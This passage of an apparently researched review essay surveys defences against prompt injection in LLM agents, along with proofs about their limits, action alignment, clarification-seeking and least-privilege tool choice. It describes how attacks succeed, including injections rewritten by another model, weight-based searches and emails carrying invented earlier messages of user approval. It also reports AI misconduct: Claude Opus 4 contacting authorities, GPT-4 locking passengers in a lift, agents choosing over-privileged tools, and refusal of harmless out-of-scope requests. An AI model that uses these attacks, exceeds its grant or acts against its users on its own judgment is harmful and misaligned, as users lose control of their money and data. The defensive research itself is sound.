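*h*′ = *h* + *f*(*h*)

*h* is the activations of a marked token as they enter the layer, and *f* is the network trained for that layer. Unmarked tokens pass through unchanged. Penman trained one such *overlay* to mean "do not execute instructions in this span". For a passage with an injected instruction, the training target was the model's response to the same passage without the injection.

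On Qwen3.5-9B, the overlay raised SEP separation from 24.3% to 98.8%, and utility stayed at about 93%. When Penman used the same examples for ordinary fine-tuning, separation was about as high, but utility fell to between 64% and 80% because the model also began to ignore extra questions from the trusted side. With the overlay, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 12.8% to zero. The model could still quote marked text, reproducing all 500 test passages exactly. The overlay has an advantage on SEP because the test items resemble its training examples, but the AgentDojo attacks don't resemble them.

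Penman's experience with the first layer may help explain ASIDE's difficulties. An earlier version of his overlay also changed the embeddings, and the model then quoted only 86.6% of marked passages exactly, compared with 98.4% without an overlay. Almost all the damage came from the network that acted on the embeddings, so he removed that network. ASIDE also changes the data at the embeddings, and Shilov and colleagues found that their version of it sometimes invented the contents of emails it was asked to summarise. The two methods differ in other ways, so the cause may not be the same.

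Attackers who adapt can still get through the overlay. When another model rewrote the injections, 10.8% succeeded, compared with 97% without the overlay. A search that used the weights succeeded in 72% of 50 cases, and in 14% after Penman trained the overlay against such attacks. No text can create or remove the mark, but the model's response to the mark is learned, and an attacker can search for text that changes that response. This also limits any guarantee based on a label.

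Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, published in September, uses a simpler edit. He compared a model's activations when it followed injected instructions with its activations when it resisted them. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *d*, a vector of length 1. The software subtracts a fixed amount *k* of this direction from every token in a tool result, usually at three layers, and then restores the original length:

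*h*′ = ‖*h*‖ (*h* − *k**d*) / ‖*h* − *k**d*‖

If the activations are (3, 4), which have length 5, the direction is (1, 0) and *k* = 3, then subtracting *k* times the direction gives (0, 4). This removes the part of the activations associated with obeying and leaves the rest. Restoring the original length gives (0, 5).

To test whether the direction causes models to obey injections or is only associated with it, Russinovich also tried the reverse edit, which adds the direction. This raised the share of injected instructions that Llama-3.1-8B followed from 13.5% to 55.8%. The rate also rose in three of the other four models, and was already 100% in the remaining one.

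Without any training of the model, CounterSteer cut the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded from between 10% and 49% to between 0.6% and 7.9% across the five models. The models kept at least 93% of their utility. Against AutoDojo, which keeps rewriting its injections in response to the defended agent, the success rate fell from 67% to 18% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73% to 19% on a Qwen model.

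All of these methods require control over the software that runs the model, so customers who use a commercial model through its provider's interface cannot add them. The gates can also act directly only in layers that use ordinary attention, which make up just a quarter of the layers in Qwen3.5-9B.

### Correct labels and misleading data

None of these methods identifies where text came from. The harness assigns the labels, and it can get them wrong. For example, it might pass an attacker's instruction to a second agent as a user message, and the gates would then treat that instruction as trusted text. The same could happen with a document pasted into the user's request.

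A mark can also override what the text itself shows. Penman trained another overlay to mean that a piece of code was in a certain programming language, whether or not it was. When he asked the model to copy marked code, it rewrote 97% of the pieces in the language the mark indicated. A model that relies this heavily on marks may be unlikely to detect a wrong one.

If the assistant repeats an injected command in its reasoning, the copy no longer has the untrusted label. Heads of Security treats everything the model generates as trusted, and neither overlays nor CounterSteer edits generated text. Russinovich tried to attack agents this way, but his attacks failed to carry over to a later turn even in undefended agents, so he leaves open whether this weakness can be exploited.

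Even a correct label doesn't show how much authority the user has given to outside text. A user who asks an assistant to do everything on an online to-do list, for example, wants it to follow instructions from a web page. Shilov and colleagues give installing software as another example, and say that strict separation is suitable only when outside text is meant purely as data. In Russinovich's main AgentDojo test on gpt-oss-20b, attacks still succeeded in some tasks where the user had told the agent to act on retrieved content, but in none of the other 141 cases.

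A correct label doesn't stop the false account number either, because the task requires the assistant to use an account number from an email. Russinovich tested a related attack, in which the agent calls the right tool with a value the attacker chose. He tried 24 wordings on each of 18 cases. With CounterSteer, at least one wording changed the value in 13 cases, whereas only 3 of 18 cases ended in a call to the attacker's tool. He could detect the model's decision to use the false value only as it generated that value, after CounterSteer had edited the email. A SecAlign version of the same model used the attacker's value in only 1 of the 18 cases, though its training had included similar wordings.

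In AutoDojo's banking tasks, where CounterSteer did worst, the most successful attack added a false item to a bill. The item contained no instruction for a label to neutralise. Closing every gate completely would keep the false item from the model, but would also stop it from reading the amount the user really owed.

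## Whether the interpreting model can give a guarantee

Training, trust labels and edited activations have all made prompt injection harder, but determined attackers have still succeeded. Two papers from June 2026 argue that even better methods cannot stop every attack as long as the model itself has to tell instructions from data or work out what the user has permitted. A guarantee must cover every possible input, including those an attacker designs, so a low failure rate in tests is not a guarantee.

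### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim to prove that no standard language model can prevent prompt injection perfectly. They look only at a model's control decisions: whether to refuse, call a tool, write to memory or route a request under some policy. Their requirement, *semantic-faithful control*, is that rewriting untrusted text without changing its meaning must never change these decisions. Let *s* be the trusted instructions, *u* and *u*′ two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and Control the probabilities the model gives to each control decision. Then:

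if *u* ≡ *u*′, Control(*s*, *u*) = Control(*s*, *u*′)

For the proof, two texts have the same meaning if they differ only in encoding, for example because one uses look-alike letters or ends in a meaningless string of characters. The model may still refuse a harmful request and carry out a harmless one, since those differ in meaning. But if it refuses an email's request to forward a contract, it must also refuse when the same email uses look-alike letters.

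The proof has three steps.

**Recovering the origin.** Suppose somebody has to guess whether a piece of text is trusted by looking only at the model's internal numbers for it. Trusted text produces one distribution of these numbers and untrusted text another. The *total variation distance* (TV) between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to the same event. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

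error = ½(1 − TV)

If the distributions are identical, TV is 0 and the guesser does no better than a coin toss. If they never overlap, TV is 1 and the guesser makes no errors. A TV of 0.9 gives an error of ½ × 0.1, or 5%. This would happen, for example, if trusted text fell in a left-hand region 90% of the time and in a middle region 10%, while untrusted text fell in a right-hand region 90% of the time and in the same middle region 10%. The guesser then makes errors only in the middle region, where it is wrong half the time.

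That 5% is an average over ordinary text, and an attacker would choose text that falls in the middle. Pant and colleagues give a second version of the formula in which the attacker chooses the untrusted text. They expect the error to approach 50% as the attacker's resources grow, but say they have not proved this.

When the model generates a tool call, its attention heads collect information from the emails as well as from the user's request, so the emails contribute to the calculation that produces the call. A model that prevented this entirely could not use the emails at all.

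An attacker can encode the same request in an unlimited number of ways, and developers can train a model on only some of them. Even if the model makes correct decisions on those, it may still make wrong decisions on the rest.

Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee semantic-faithful control. They don't claim that all defences are useless or equally weak.

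### Problems with the proof

The first step requires the two distributions to overlap. They do for single tokens, because "send" has the same embedding in a request and in an email. But a model makes its decisions from later representations, which also reflect the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues assume that these overlap too, arguing that the model could not otherwise process user input in the same space as instructions. This does not follow, because a model could use one of the thousands of numbers in each representation to record the role, with 0 for instructions and 1 for data, and represent the content identically in all the others. The two distributions would then never overlap.

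Edelman and colleagues constructed a small network that shows a model with shared embeddings can recover every role exactly from the special tokens. Pant and colleagues object that an attacker can type the markers into untrusted text, but a correctly configured tokenizer never turns such text into special tokens.

Present models may still have the overlap, and the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured suggests that many do. Pant and colleagues ran 300 system prompts and 300 user messages through Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results at five layers. Their measurements cannot settle the question because they used *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a different distance from the one in the theorem. The MMD rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. Pant and colleagues interpret this as incomplete separation.

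However, MMD also depends on how far apart the values are. If all trusted text produced one point and all untrusted text another, TV would be 1 and an observer could always tell the two apart. MMD could still range from just above 0 to about 1.41, depending on the distance between the points. A value of 0.76 is therefore compatible with perfect separation. The two sets of texts also differed in subject and style, so the measurements do not isolate the effect of the role.

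The third step is sound, but it does not establish the conclusion. It shows that finite training cannot certify that a model treats every encoding alike. The last lines of the proof move from this to the stronger claim that some encoding will change the model's decision, without further argument. A finite set of test cases cannot certify a sorting program either, yet many sorting programs are correct on every input, and a programmer can prove it by analysing the code. Nobody has such an analysis for a large language model's control decisions. This is a good reason not to promise a guarantee today, but it does not show that a guarantee is impossible.

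There is good evidence that particular models fail the requirement. Pant and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which researchers searched for meaningless strings that turned refusals into compliance. Their own experiment adds little to this evidence, because the two models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, refused every time under five known attacks. The attacks did change the length and wording of the answers, but Pant and colleagues accept that this is not a violation under their strict definition.

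Semantic-faithful control is also a poor measure of resistance to prompt injection. An assistant that forwards the contract whenever an email asks, however the request is encoded, satisfies the definition. An assistant that ignores plainly worded injections and refuses garbled ones violates it, though no attacker gains anything. Proving that semantic-faithful control is impossible therefore would not by itself show that prompt injection is unavoidable.

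### What the theorem counts as an escape

Pant and colleagues exclude from their proof any architecture that separates instructions from data by construction. They name *ASIDE* as an early example because an attacker cannot forge its rotation of the data embeddings. But the rotation affects only the first step of the proof. Attention still carries the contents of an email into the decision, and developers still train the model on a finite number of examples. Attacks on models with the rotation succeeded less often, but some still worked.

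Other architectures on their list do restrict how data can influence the decision. For example, a developer could block attention from untrusted text to the part of the model that authorises tool calls, or leave the authorisation to a separate program. But the invoice assistant needs the amounts in the emails. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that, in general, a model can act on data only if that data influences its later outputs.

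*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, April 2026) proves a limit on *wrappers*, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. A wrapper cannot have all three of these properties: it leaves safe prompts unchanged, it makes every output safe, and it is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites. This impossibility result was published before the theorem by Pant and colleagues, although they believe theirs is the first specific to prompt injection.

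A simplified case shows why. Let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with larger numbers more dangerous and only those below 0.5 safe. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it makes no sudden jumps, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is unsafe. The theorem requires a space of prompts without gaps, though Bhatt and colleagues also prove related results for discrete prompts. They state that their results do not rule out training, changes to the architecture or filters with a sharp cut-off, so the theorem does not settle what the interpreting model itself can achieve.

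### Action alignment

Even if the assistant knew exactly where each piece of text came from, it could not tell from that how much the user had permitted. This second problem is central to Li and Zhao's case against relying on the model in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. They first distinguish harmful content from harmful actions. Instructions for a crime are equally harmful whoever asked for them, so a model can learn to recognise them from the text. But the same tool call paying a supplier $400 is correct if the user asked the assistant to pay this week's bills, and a violation if the user asked only for a list of them.

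The harm therefore depends on how the authority an action uses, auth(*a*), relates to the grant, *A*. Li and Zhao define *action alignment* as the combination of three properties, which they call coordinates:

- **Competence:** the action accomplishes what the user intends.
- **Restraint:** the action stays within the grant, or auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*.
- **Resistance:** the action does not follow a malicious request or an instruction injected through an untrusted channel.

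An assistant fails on competence if it refuses to pay a bill the user wants paid. If it pays the bill using a tool with access to all of the company's accounts when the user has granted access to only one, it completes the task but fails on restraint.

Li and Zhao point out that the usual safety score cannot detect the second failure. The score depends only on whether a request was malicious and whether the agent refused. Both are the same whichever payment tool the agent uses, so no score calculated from them alone can measure restraint. They are right about this, which is a good reason to report the three properties separately.

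They then make the much stronger claim that no training on inputs and outputs can make an agent's actions safe, because the grant is missing from the text the model receives. They first describe safe action as "hard to learn", but conclude that such methods are "structurally incapable" of producing it. The payment example doesn't support that conclusion. It shows that the grant is missing from the output, but the model also has the input, which contains the user's request and often much information about what the user has permitted.

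Their evidence from models without defence training has a similar weakness. In a benchmark by Li, Zhao and others, even the strongest model chose the wrong skill for more than a third of requests. Li and Zhao explain that broad tools are often easier to call than narrow ones because they require fewer arguments. If so, the model may have had the information it needed but used it badly.

### Writing the grant into the input

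The obvious reply to Li and Zhao is that the developer can state the grant explicitly. For example, a developer could tell the assistant that it may pay only suppliers on a certain list, and no more than $500 each. The model would then have the information it needs to compare a proposed payment with the grant.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested a simple form of this. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked for an internal action that the user had authorised, such as creating a ticket, and for a message to an outside contact, which the user had not approved. At first the assistant received only a description of what it was allowed to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external communication needed their approval, the rate fell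 to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

This is evidence against the "structurally incapable" claim, since adding a sentence to the input removed most of the violations. But it falls well short of a guarantee, because GPT-5.2 still broke an explicit rule in 12 scenarios, and no violations in 100 trials is compatible with a true violation rate of about 3%. The tests also didn't include anyone attacking the assistants.

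Li and Zhao can answer that the model still has to interpret a written grant. It must work out whether a particular message needs approval, and an attacker can falsely claim that the user has already approved it. They would keep the grant in a separate program that checks each action. But somebody has to write that grant too, and they list as open problems how to specify authority for open-ended tasks and how much authority a system may infer.

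When a model writes the rules for the separate program, the system still relies on a model's interpretation. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested several defences of this kind on 15 open models, most of them small. The defence in which the model writes a policy about which tools it may use let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. Another, in which the model writes a graph of the planned steps, let attacks through on 13, and a third, in which it writes a list of constraints, did so on 11. Larger models might write better rules, but these results cannot show whether they do.

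Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by not letting the model write the rules. Their system, CapLite, blocks any action that changes something unless the user's request states whom or what the action will affect. The request "Pay the invoices in my inbox that fall due this week" names no supplier, so the assistant could not pay any of those invoices.

The objection therefore applies to external checks as well as to models, but less severely. A program can set the grant once, before the assistant opens the first email, when no attacker's text is present, and a person can inspect that grant. A model that interprets the grant again before each action does so with the attacker's text in its context.

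### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that text often has no fixed status as either an instruction to follow or data to ignore, which would make a written grant harder to apply. They draw on *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the norms of the setting. For example, a doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

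The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five headings to an agent's actions. The sender is whoever originated the request, and the user sets the conditions by what they delegate to the agent.

One of their examples is an email from a contracts department with a draft agreement attached. The email says that an automated reply from the recipient's assistant, confirming receipt, would be fine. The assistant should reply if the user has asked it to confirm receipt of finalised contracts, but should not reply to the same email if the user has asked only for a summary of pending emails.

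They built 4,200 pairs of emails around such cases and tested Llama 3.3 70B with and without Meta SecAlign's training against prompt injection. When the user had authorised replies, both versions replied more than 97% of the time. When the user had asked only for a summary, the undefended model still replied to 49.8% of the emails that contained an ordinary invitation, and the trained model replied to 85.1%. The training seems to have made the model worse at respecting the limits of the request.

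The test may exaggerate both failures. In the system prompt, the researchers told the assistant to send emails without asking whenever this was appropriate, and listed "common communication norms" among the things that make an email appropriate. A brief acknowledgement to someone who has invited one could reasonably qualify, but the researchers counted every such reply as wrong.

### Two situations that look the same

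Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also offer an impossibility argument, which needs no assumptions about how the model works. Suppose a regular supplier writes that its bank account has changed. In one situation this is true and the assistant should pay the new account. In the other, a criminal has sent the same message from the supplier's compromised mailbox. If everything the assistant can observe is the same in both, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. Its chance of paying the criminal is *p*, and its chance of wrongly withholding a genuine payment is 1 − *p*:

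*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

An assistant that pays 10% of the time in these circumstances will pay 10% of the criminals and leave 90% of the genuine suppliers unpaid. No policy can bring both error rates below 50%.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only if such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls, so the theorem does not establish the "always" in their title. For example, if the assistant can telephone the supplier on a known number, the two situations no longer look the same. The theorem applies equally to a human clerk or an external program with the same information. It therefore supports giving the decision-maker more evidence, and moving the decision out of the model achieves nothing unless the new decision-maker has evidence that the model lacked.

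In their most successful attack, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write and revise emails to an assistant running on the same model, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. At least one email got the assistant to send a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. Most often, the successful email contained an invented earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. A mail program could have checked whether the user had ever sent the quoted message, but the assistant in the test had no tool for doing so.

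Seeing what the user normally delegates also helps agents, though some benefit more than others. In another test, the researchers gave agents a request that went beyond what the user had delegated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried it out 29.9% of the time with no history and 7.0% after a series of legitimate requests. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell only from 36.2% to 24.5%. An attacker who can influence the history could use it to make later requests seem normal.

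### No guarantee does not mean no use

None of these arguments proves that a sufficiently persistent attacker will always defeat a model's separation of instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* only conjectures this, based on the repeated failure of such defences. The conjecture is a sensible working assumption for someone choosing a defence now. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives a practical reason for it: if separation holds only with some probability, an attacker can use automated search to find the cases where it fails.

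A model that fails under such a search can still stop many attacks that take less effort. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that a robust model reduces the burden on other defences, and objects only to making security depend on it. Li and Zhao argue that once an external check provides the guarantee, developers even have a reason to remove defences from the model, because defence training can make it worse at its tasks.

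A check on the grant alone can miss violations of Li and Zhao's three properties. Suppose the grant allows payments of up to $500 to any supplier on a list, and an injected instruction tells the assistant to pay a listed supplier's $300 bill a month early. The payment satisfies restraint, so the check allows it. But it fails on resistance, and if the assistant obeys, the user's money goes out a month too soon. Li and Zhao want the external check to also consider where the controlling instruction came from. The program would then have to know which text led the model to propose the payment, and they list tracking this through several tool calls as another open problem.

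One advantage of external rules over training is that removing a permission from a fixed policy never allows an action that was forbidden before, provided the software enforces the policy correctly. Training a model to resist one kind of impersonation can make it more vulnerable to another.

A proof about external rules can also allow for a model that obeys the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof about agents that follow a plan fixed before they read any untrusted text. The proof shows that an injection cannot make such an agent leak more than its plan already would if, by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the software has permanently withdrawn the tools an injection could use. It assumes that each injection asks for a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It does not cover agents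 whose model chooses every call as it goes, such as the invoice assistant, because they have no original plan to compare their behaviour with.

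## Deciding what the user's request means and permits

An assistant can misread what the user wants even if it always identifies the speaker correctly. A user who writes "Pay the invoices in my inbox that fall due this week" hasn't specified which of two company accounts to pay from, or what to do about an invoice they are disputing. The assistant can act on its best guess, ask the user, refuse, or narrow the task, for instance by paying the invoices that are clearly due and listing the rest. An assistant that asks about every invoice saves the user little work, but a payment from the wrong account may be hard to reverse.

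### When to act and when to ask

Agents sometimes act when they should hold back. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examined two older OpenAI models, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini, on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and found premature commitments in 11.1% of 540 episodes. The rate was 19.3% on airline tasks and 0.8% on retail tasks. Few of the retail tasks require a refusal, which may explain the difference. If so, an agent can look careful simply because few of the tasks in its test require it to hold back.

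The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to ask for clarification when a goal is ambiguous or lacks key details. The prompts in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) do this, and also tell the agent to rate its confidence in each action from 0 to 1. But a low rating doesn't show what the agent should do instead of acting. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) tested a confidence score on 32 requests, 24 of which the model should not have carried out as asked. With an ordinary prompt, the model went ahead with 10 of the 24. With the score it went ahead with none, but it abstained even when it should have asked a question or requested support. The sample is small, but the invoice task illustrates the problem, since low confidence can stop a payment from the wrong account without prompting the assistant to ask which account is right.

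*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) addresses this by having the model list several possible actions and give each a confidence score. The system keeps every action that scores above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot takes it, and if several remain, it asks for help. For example, someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot would ask for help if the bowls scored 0.48 and 0.45, but not if they scored 0.90 and 0.05.

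The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past tasks whose right answers are known. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate ε and sets the threshold low enough that the list includes the right step in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases. This guarantee holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate, but poor scores lead to longer lists and more questions. The guarantee is an average over tasks like those used to set the threshold, so it doesn't cover unusual requests or ones designed to mislead the model.

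*Risk-Controlled Commitment in Instruction-Following Agents*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, compares acting, abstaining and spending more computation. Its agents move around a simple grid and receive instructions that are normal, ambiguous, conflicting, invalid or empty. The study compares three designs on models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families:

- A language model converts the instruction into a goal once, and a conventional planner carries it out.
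- The same system acts only if the model's confidence in the goal passes a threshold.
- A language model chooses every step as it goes, which takes far more computation.

*Coverage* is the share of normal instructions that the agent acts on, and the *wrong-commit rate* is the share of uncertain instructions that it acts on when it shouldn't. Suppose one threshold gives 95% coverage and an 8% wrong-commit rate, while a stricter one gives 85% and 2%. If the wrong-commit rate can't exceed 5%, the designer has to choose the stricter threshold and accept lower coverage.

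The study chose thresholds this way, but required the upper end of a confidence interval for the wrong-commit rate to be below the limit. This rules out thresholds that did well on only a few examples. At 95% confidence, showing that a threshold's rate is below 5% would take at least 59 uncertain instructions, even with no mistakes. In new tests, the chosen threshold kept the rate under 5% for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. So even in a simple grid, a threshold that passed on one set of examples could fail on another.

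Without a threshold, the first design handled normal instructions reliably and with few tokens, but it made wrong commitments on uncertain ones at a rate that varied by model. The step-by-step design used orders of magnitude more tokens and was no better at deciding when to act. It had neither a rule for abstaining nor a check on its decisions, so extra computation might still help in a system with both.

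### What refusal catches and misses

Developers usually enforce safety at the interpretation step by training the model to refuse. Li and Zhao trace this practice to chatbots, where it makes sense because a model that declines to write something harmful has prevented the harm. For an agent, the safe response is often to do the task with less authority. Refusal rules this out because it rejects the whole task.

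In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested which requests a model refuses when some may be unsuitable for the particular agent. They built 887 examples for 35 invented agents and sorted them into four classes. *Benign* requests fit the agent's purpose. *Out-of-scope* requests fall outside it without bad intent, such as asking an invoice assistant to plan a holiday. *Abusive* requests deliberately try to use the agent for something else, and *malicious* requests contain an attack. The table shows the percentage of benign requests the model fully completed and the percentage of requests in each other class it fully refused.

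| Request | No protection | DataFilter | Intent profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 97 | 90 | 91 |
| Out of scope | 49 | 67 | 85 |
| Abusive | 85 | 90 | 96 |
| Malicious | 44 | 66 | 66 |

Without protection, the model refused most abusive requests but only about half of the out-of-scope ones, which contain nothing harmful. The 44% for malicious requests is harder to interpret because the test required a full refusal. In 81 of the 185 malicious examples, the attack was in material such as a tool result, and an agent that ignored the attack and finished the user's own task may have counted as a failure.

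DataFilter is an existing defence that removes injected instructions from the input. In Copty and colleagues' own method, a model first compiles an *intent profile* of the agent, which sets out its purpose, the tasks it may perform, the tools it may use, the data it may access and what it must not do. The profile is based on the organisation's policies, the description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration, in that order of priority. The method then uses the profile to rewrite or block each request, so it can narrow a task as well as refuse it. This reduced the share of benign requests that the agent fully completed from 97% to 91%.

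Copty and colleagues also tested whether a model could sort the examples into the four classes. They report F1, which is high only if the model finds most examples of a class and is usually right when it assigns that class. With the agent's original documents, the average F1 was 45%, barely above the 43% for a model given no information about the agent. With the profile, the average was 79%, and F1 for out-of-scope requests rose from 8% to 76%.

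This is a surprisingly large gain from reorganising documents the model already had. The test's design may explain part of it. The same Microsoft model wrote the profiles and filtered out unclear test examples, so the benchmark may favour requests that match how that model describes an agent's purpose. However, the researchers checked 100 examples by hand and found 98 correctly labelled.

A further test on AgentDojo avoids this problem, since the benchmark's own software determines whether an attack succeeded. A monitor scored the complete records of more than 10,000 runs. A successful attack scored higher than a run without one 94.9% of the time with the profile and 89.7% with the agent's original configuration. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request, reached 90.9%. But at the test's fixed threshold, about a quarter of the profile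 monitor's alarms were false, compared with 4% for AlignmentCheck. Almost a quarter of the runs were successful attacks, and false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms where attacks are rarer. The monitor also judged runs only after they had finished, when any payment would already have gone out.

### Training a model to consult written rules

Developers can also write down what the model should do and train it to apply the text. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* does this. A model criticises and revises its own responses using principles from a written constitution, and a new model learns from the revisions. A model then judges which of two responses follows a principle better, and further training uses these judgements. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, introduced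 in 2024, trains a model to recall the relevant parts of a safety policy and reason about them before it answers each request.

A model that reasons about a policy can judge a request by whether the policy allows it rather than by how alarming it sounds. But a general policy cannot specify what a user has authorized for a particular task. For example, it might forbid fraud and require care with money, but the model can't tell from it whether this user wants a disputed invoice paid.

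Models also have to interpret the policy. The researchers, mostly from Princeton, gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm and otherwise require it to obey. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple got in and asked for the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in to protect them. Once it heard that some time had passed, it decided that holding them longer would do more harm than good and let them out. The rules stayed the same, but they did not specify how to weigh one harm against another.

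Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the authorities when it judged a user's behaviour to be seriously immoral. In a blog post about their paper *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest that the wording of Anthropic's constitution may explain this. The constitution asked for responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run", and reporting a user who fakes a clinical trial could be one way to follow that instruction. The paper itself says that such a causal link is difficult to draw.

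### How far readers of the same rule disagree

The Princeton team measured how often five open models disagreed about whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

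These figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, because a single dissenting model counts as a lack of consensus. If each of the five models independently departed from the usual reading 13% of the time, they would all agree in 0.87⁵, or about 50%, of cases. The wording of the rules may also have contributed to the disagreement. The original rules ask which of two responses is better, and the researchers rewrote them as requirements for a single response. Judging whether a single response, such as a recipe, shows concern for humanity is harder than judging which of two responses shows more.

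For their main measure, the researchers used *entropy*, which also reflects how evenly the panel splits:

*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*)

Here *P*(*y*) is the share of models that give verdict *y*, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. If all five models agree, *D* is 0. A split of four to one gives 0.72 and a split of three to two gives 0.97.

Courts reduce this kind of disagreement with *canons of interpretation*, conventions for reading legal texts. The team turned such conventions into 12 instructions for the models, such as to read a rule narrowly, keeping to its words, or broadly, according to its purpose. They tested these on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. For all five, entropy was highest or close to highest when the models had no instruction on how to read the rule. How much an instruction helped depended on the rule. Many of the 12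 reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

Their other method, *rule refinement*, changes the rule and leaves the readers alone. One model reads the rule in the light of each of the 12 instructions in turn, as a stand-in for 12 different readers. Another process then repeatedly rewrites the rule to reduce disagreement among them. The general goal is to find the set of rules *C* that minimises

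max *D*(*s*) + λΩ(*C*)

The first term is the disagreement in the worst situation *s*. Ω penalises undesirable rewrites, such as very long ones or ones that stray far from the original, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. He and colleagues report that both methods significantly improved agreement across the panel.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that a reading matches what the user wants. "Never pay an invoice" is clearer than "pay the invoices that fall due this week", and no reader would disagree about its meaning, but it isn't what the user wants. The penalty discourages such changes without ruling them out. The canons don't rule out misreadings either, because five models that all read a rule too narrowly have an entropy of zero.

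Without guidance, all five models tended to read the rules broadly. A broad reading of a prohibition makes the model more cautious. If models also read permissions broadly, which the study did not test, an assistant would assume it had more authority than the user meant to give.

### From a stated limit to a chosen tool

Researchers were training agents to follow limits stated in words before today's language-model agents existed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) presented HazardWorld, a set of simulated grids and robot tasks in which an agent collects rewards while obeying a sentence that a crowd worker wrote. Some sentences limit how often the agent may enter a dangerous area, such as crossing lava at most five times. Others require it to keep a certain distance from something, or forbid an area only after an earlier event,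 such as water once the agent has walked on grass.

The agent has two parts. A *constraint interpreter* converts the sentence and the agent's surroundings into a map of restricted squares and a number of permitted visits, and a separate network chooses the moves. For the lava rule, the interpreter should mark the lava squares and give the number five. Because the parts are separate, the agent can reuse the interpreter when it learns a new task with different rewards. But if the interpreter's map is wrong, the agent can avoid every marked square and still break the rule.

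Yang and colleagues tested the agent on sentences it had not seen in training, without penalties that might reveal its mistakes. It earned up to 11 times the reward of existing methods and committed up to 1.8 times fewer violations. The benchmark remained far from solved, especially for complex rules. The test sentences expressed the same kinds of rule as the training sentences, so the results show that the agent could handle new wording, but not whether it could handle a new kind of rule. The training goal is only to keep the average penalty for violations below a threshold, so it permits some violations.

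Current agents can understand far more complicated text, but they may still choose more authority than a task needs. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides much of the evidence that Li and Zhao cite for this. Its benchmark covers email, online shopping and file management. Each area has 56 to 62 tools and 20 *skills*, which are documents that describe a type of task, its limits and the usual tools. The researchers ranked both skills and tools on five levels of privilege but did not show the ranking to the models.

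In one test, models chose a skill for each of 600 requests, and the correct choice was the least privileged skill that could do the job. Ten models from 2026 failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, nearly always by choosing a skill with too much privilege. They failed on only 3.3% to 16.7% of clear requests, but on 75.3% to 87.3% of those whose wording suggested a broader scope than necessary. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, since users whose words suggest a broad scope sometimes mean it, and the benchmark always counts the narrower reading as correct.

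In the other test, Li and colleagues gave each model the right skill, including its written limits, and asked which tools it would use for each of 1,543 requests. Failure rates ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%. When the narrow tool required more details than the broad one, such as which folder or account to use, every model failed at least 75.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash failed on 97.8% of these requests, compared with 4.5% of straightforward ones. The researchers deliberately made the broader tools easier to call, so the results show that this convenience affects which tools models choose, but not how common it is among real tools.

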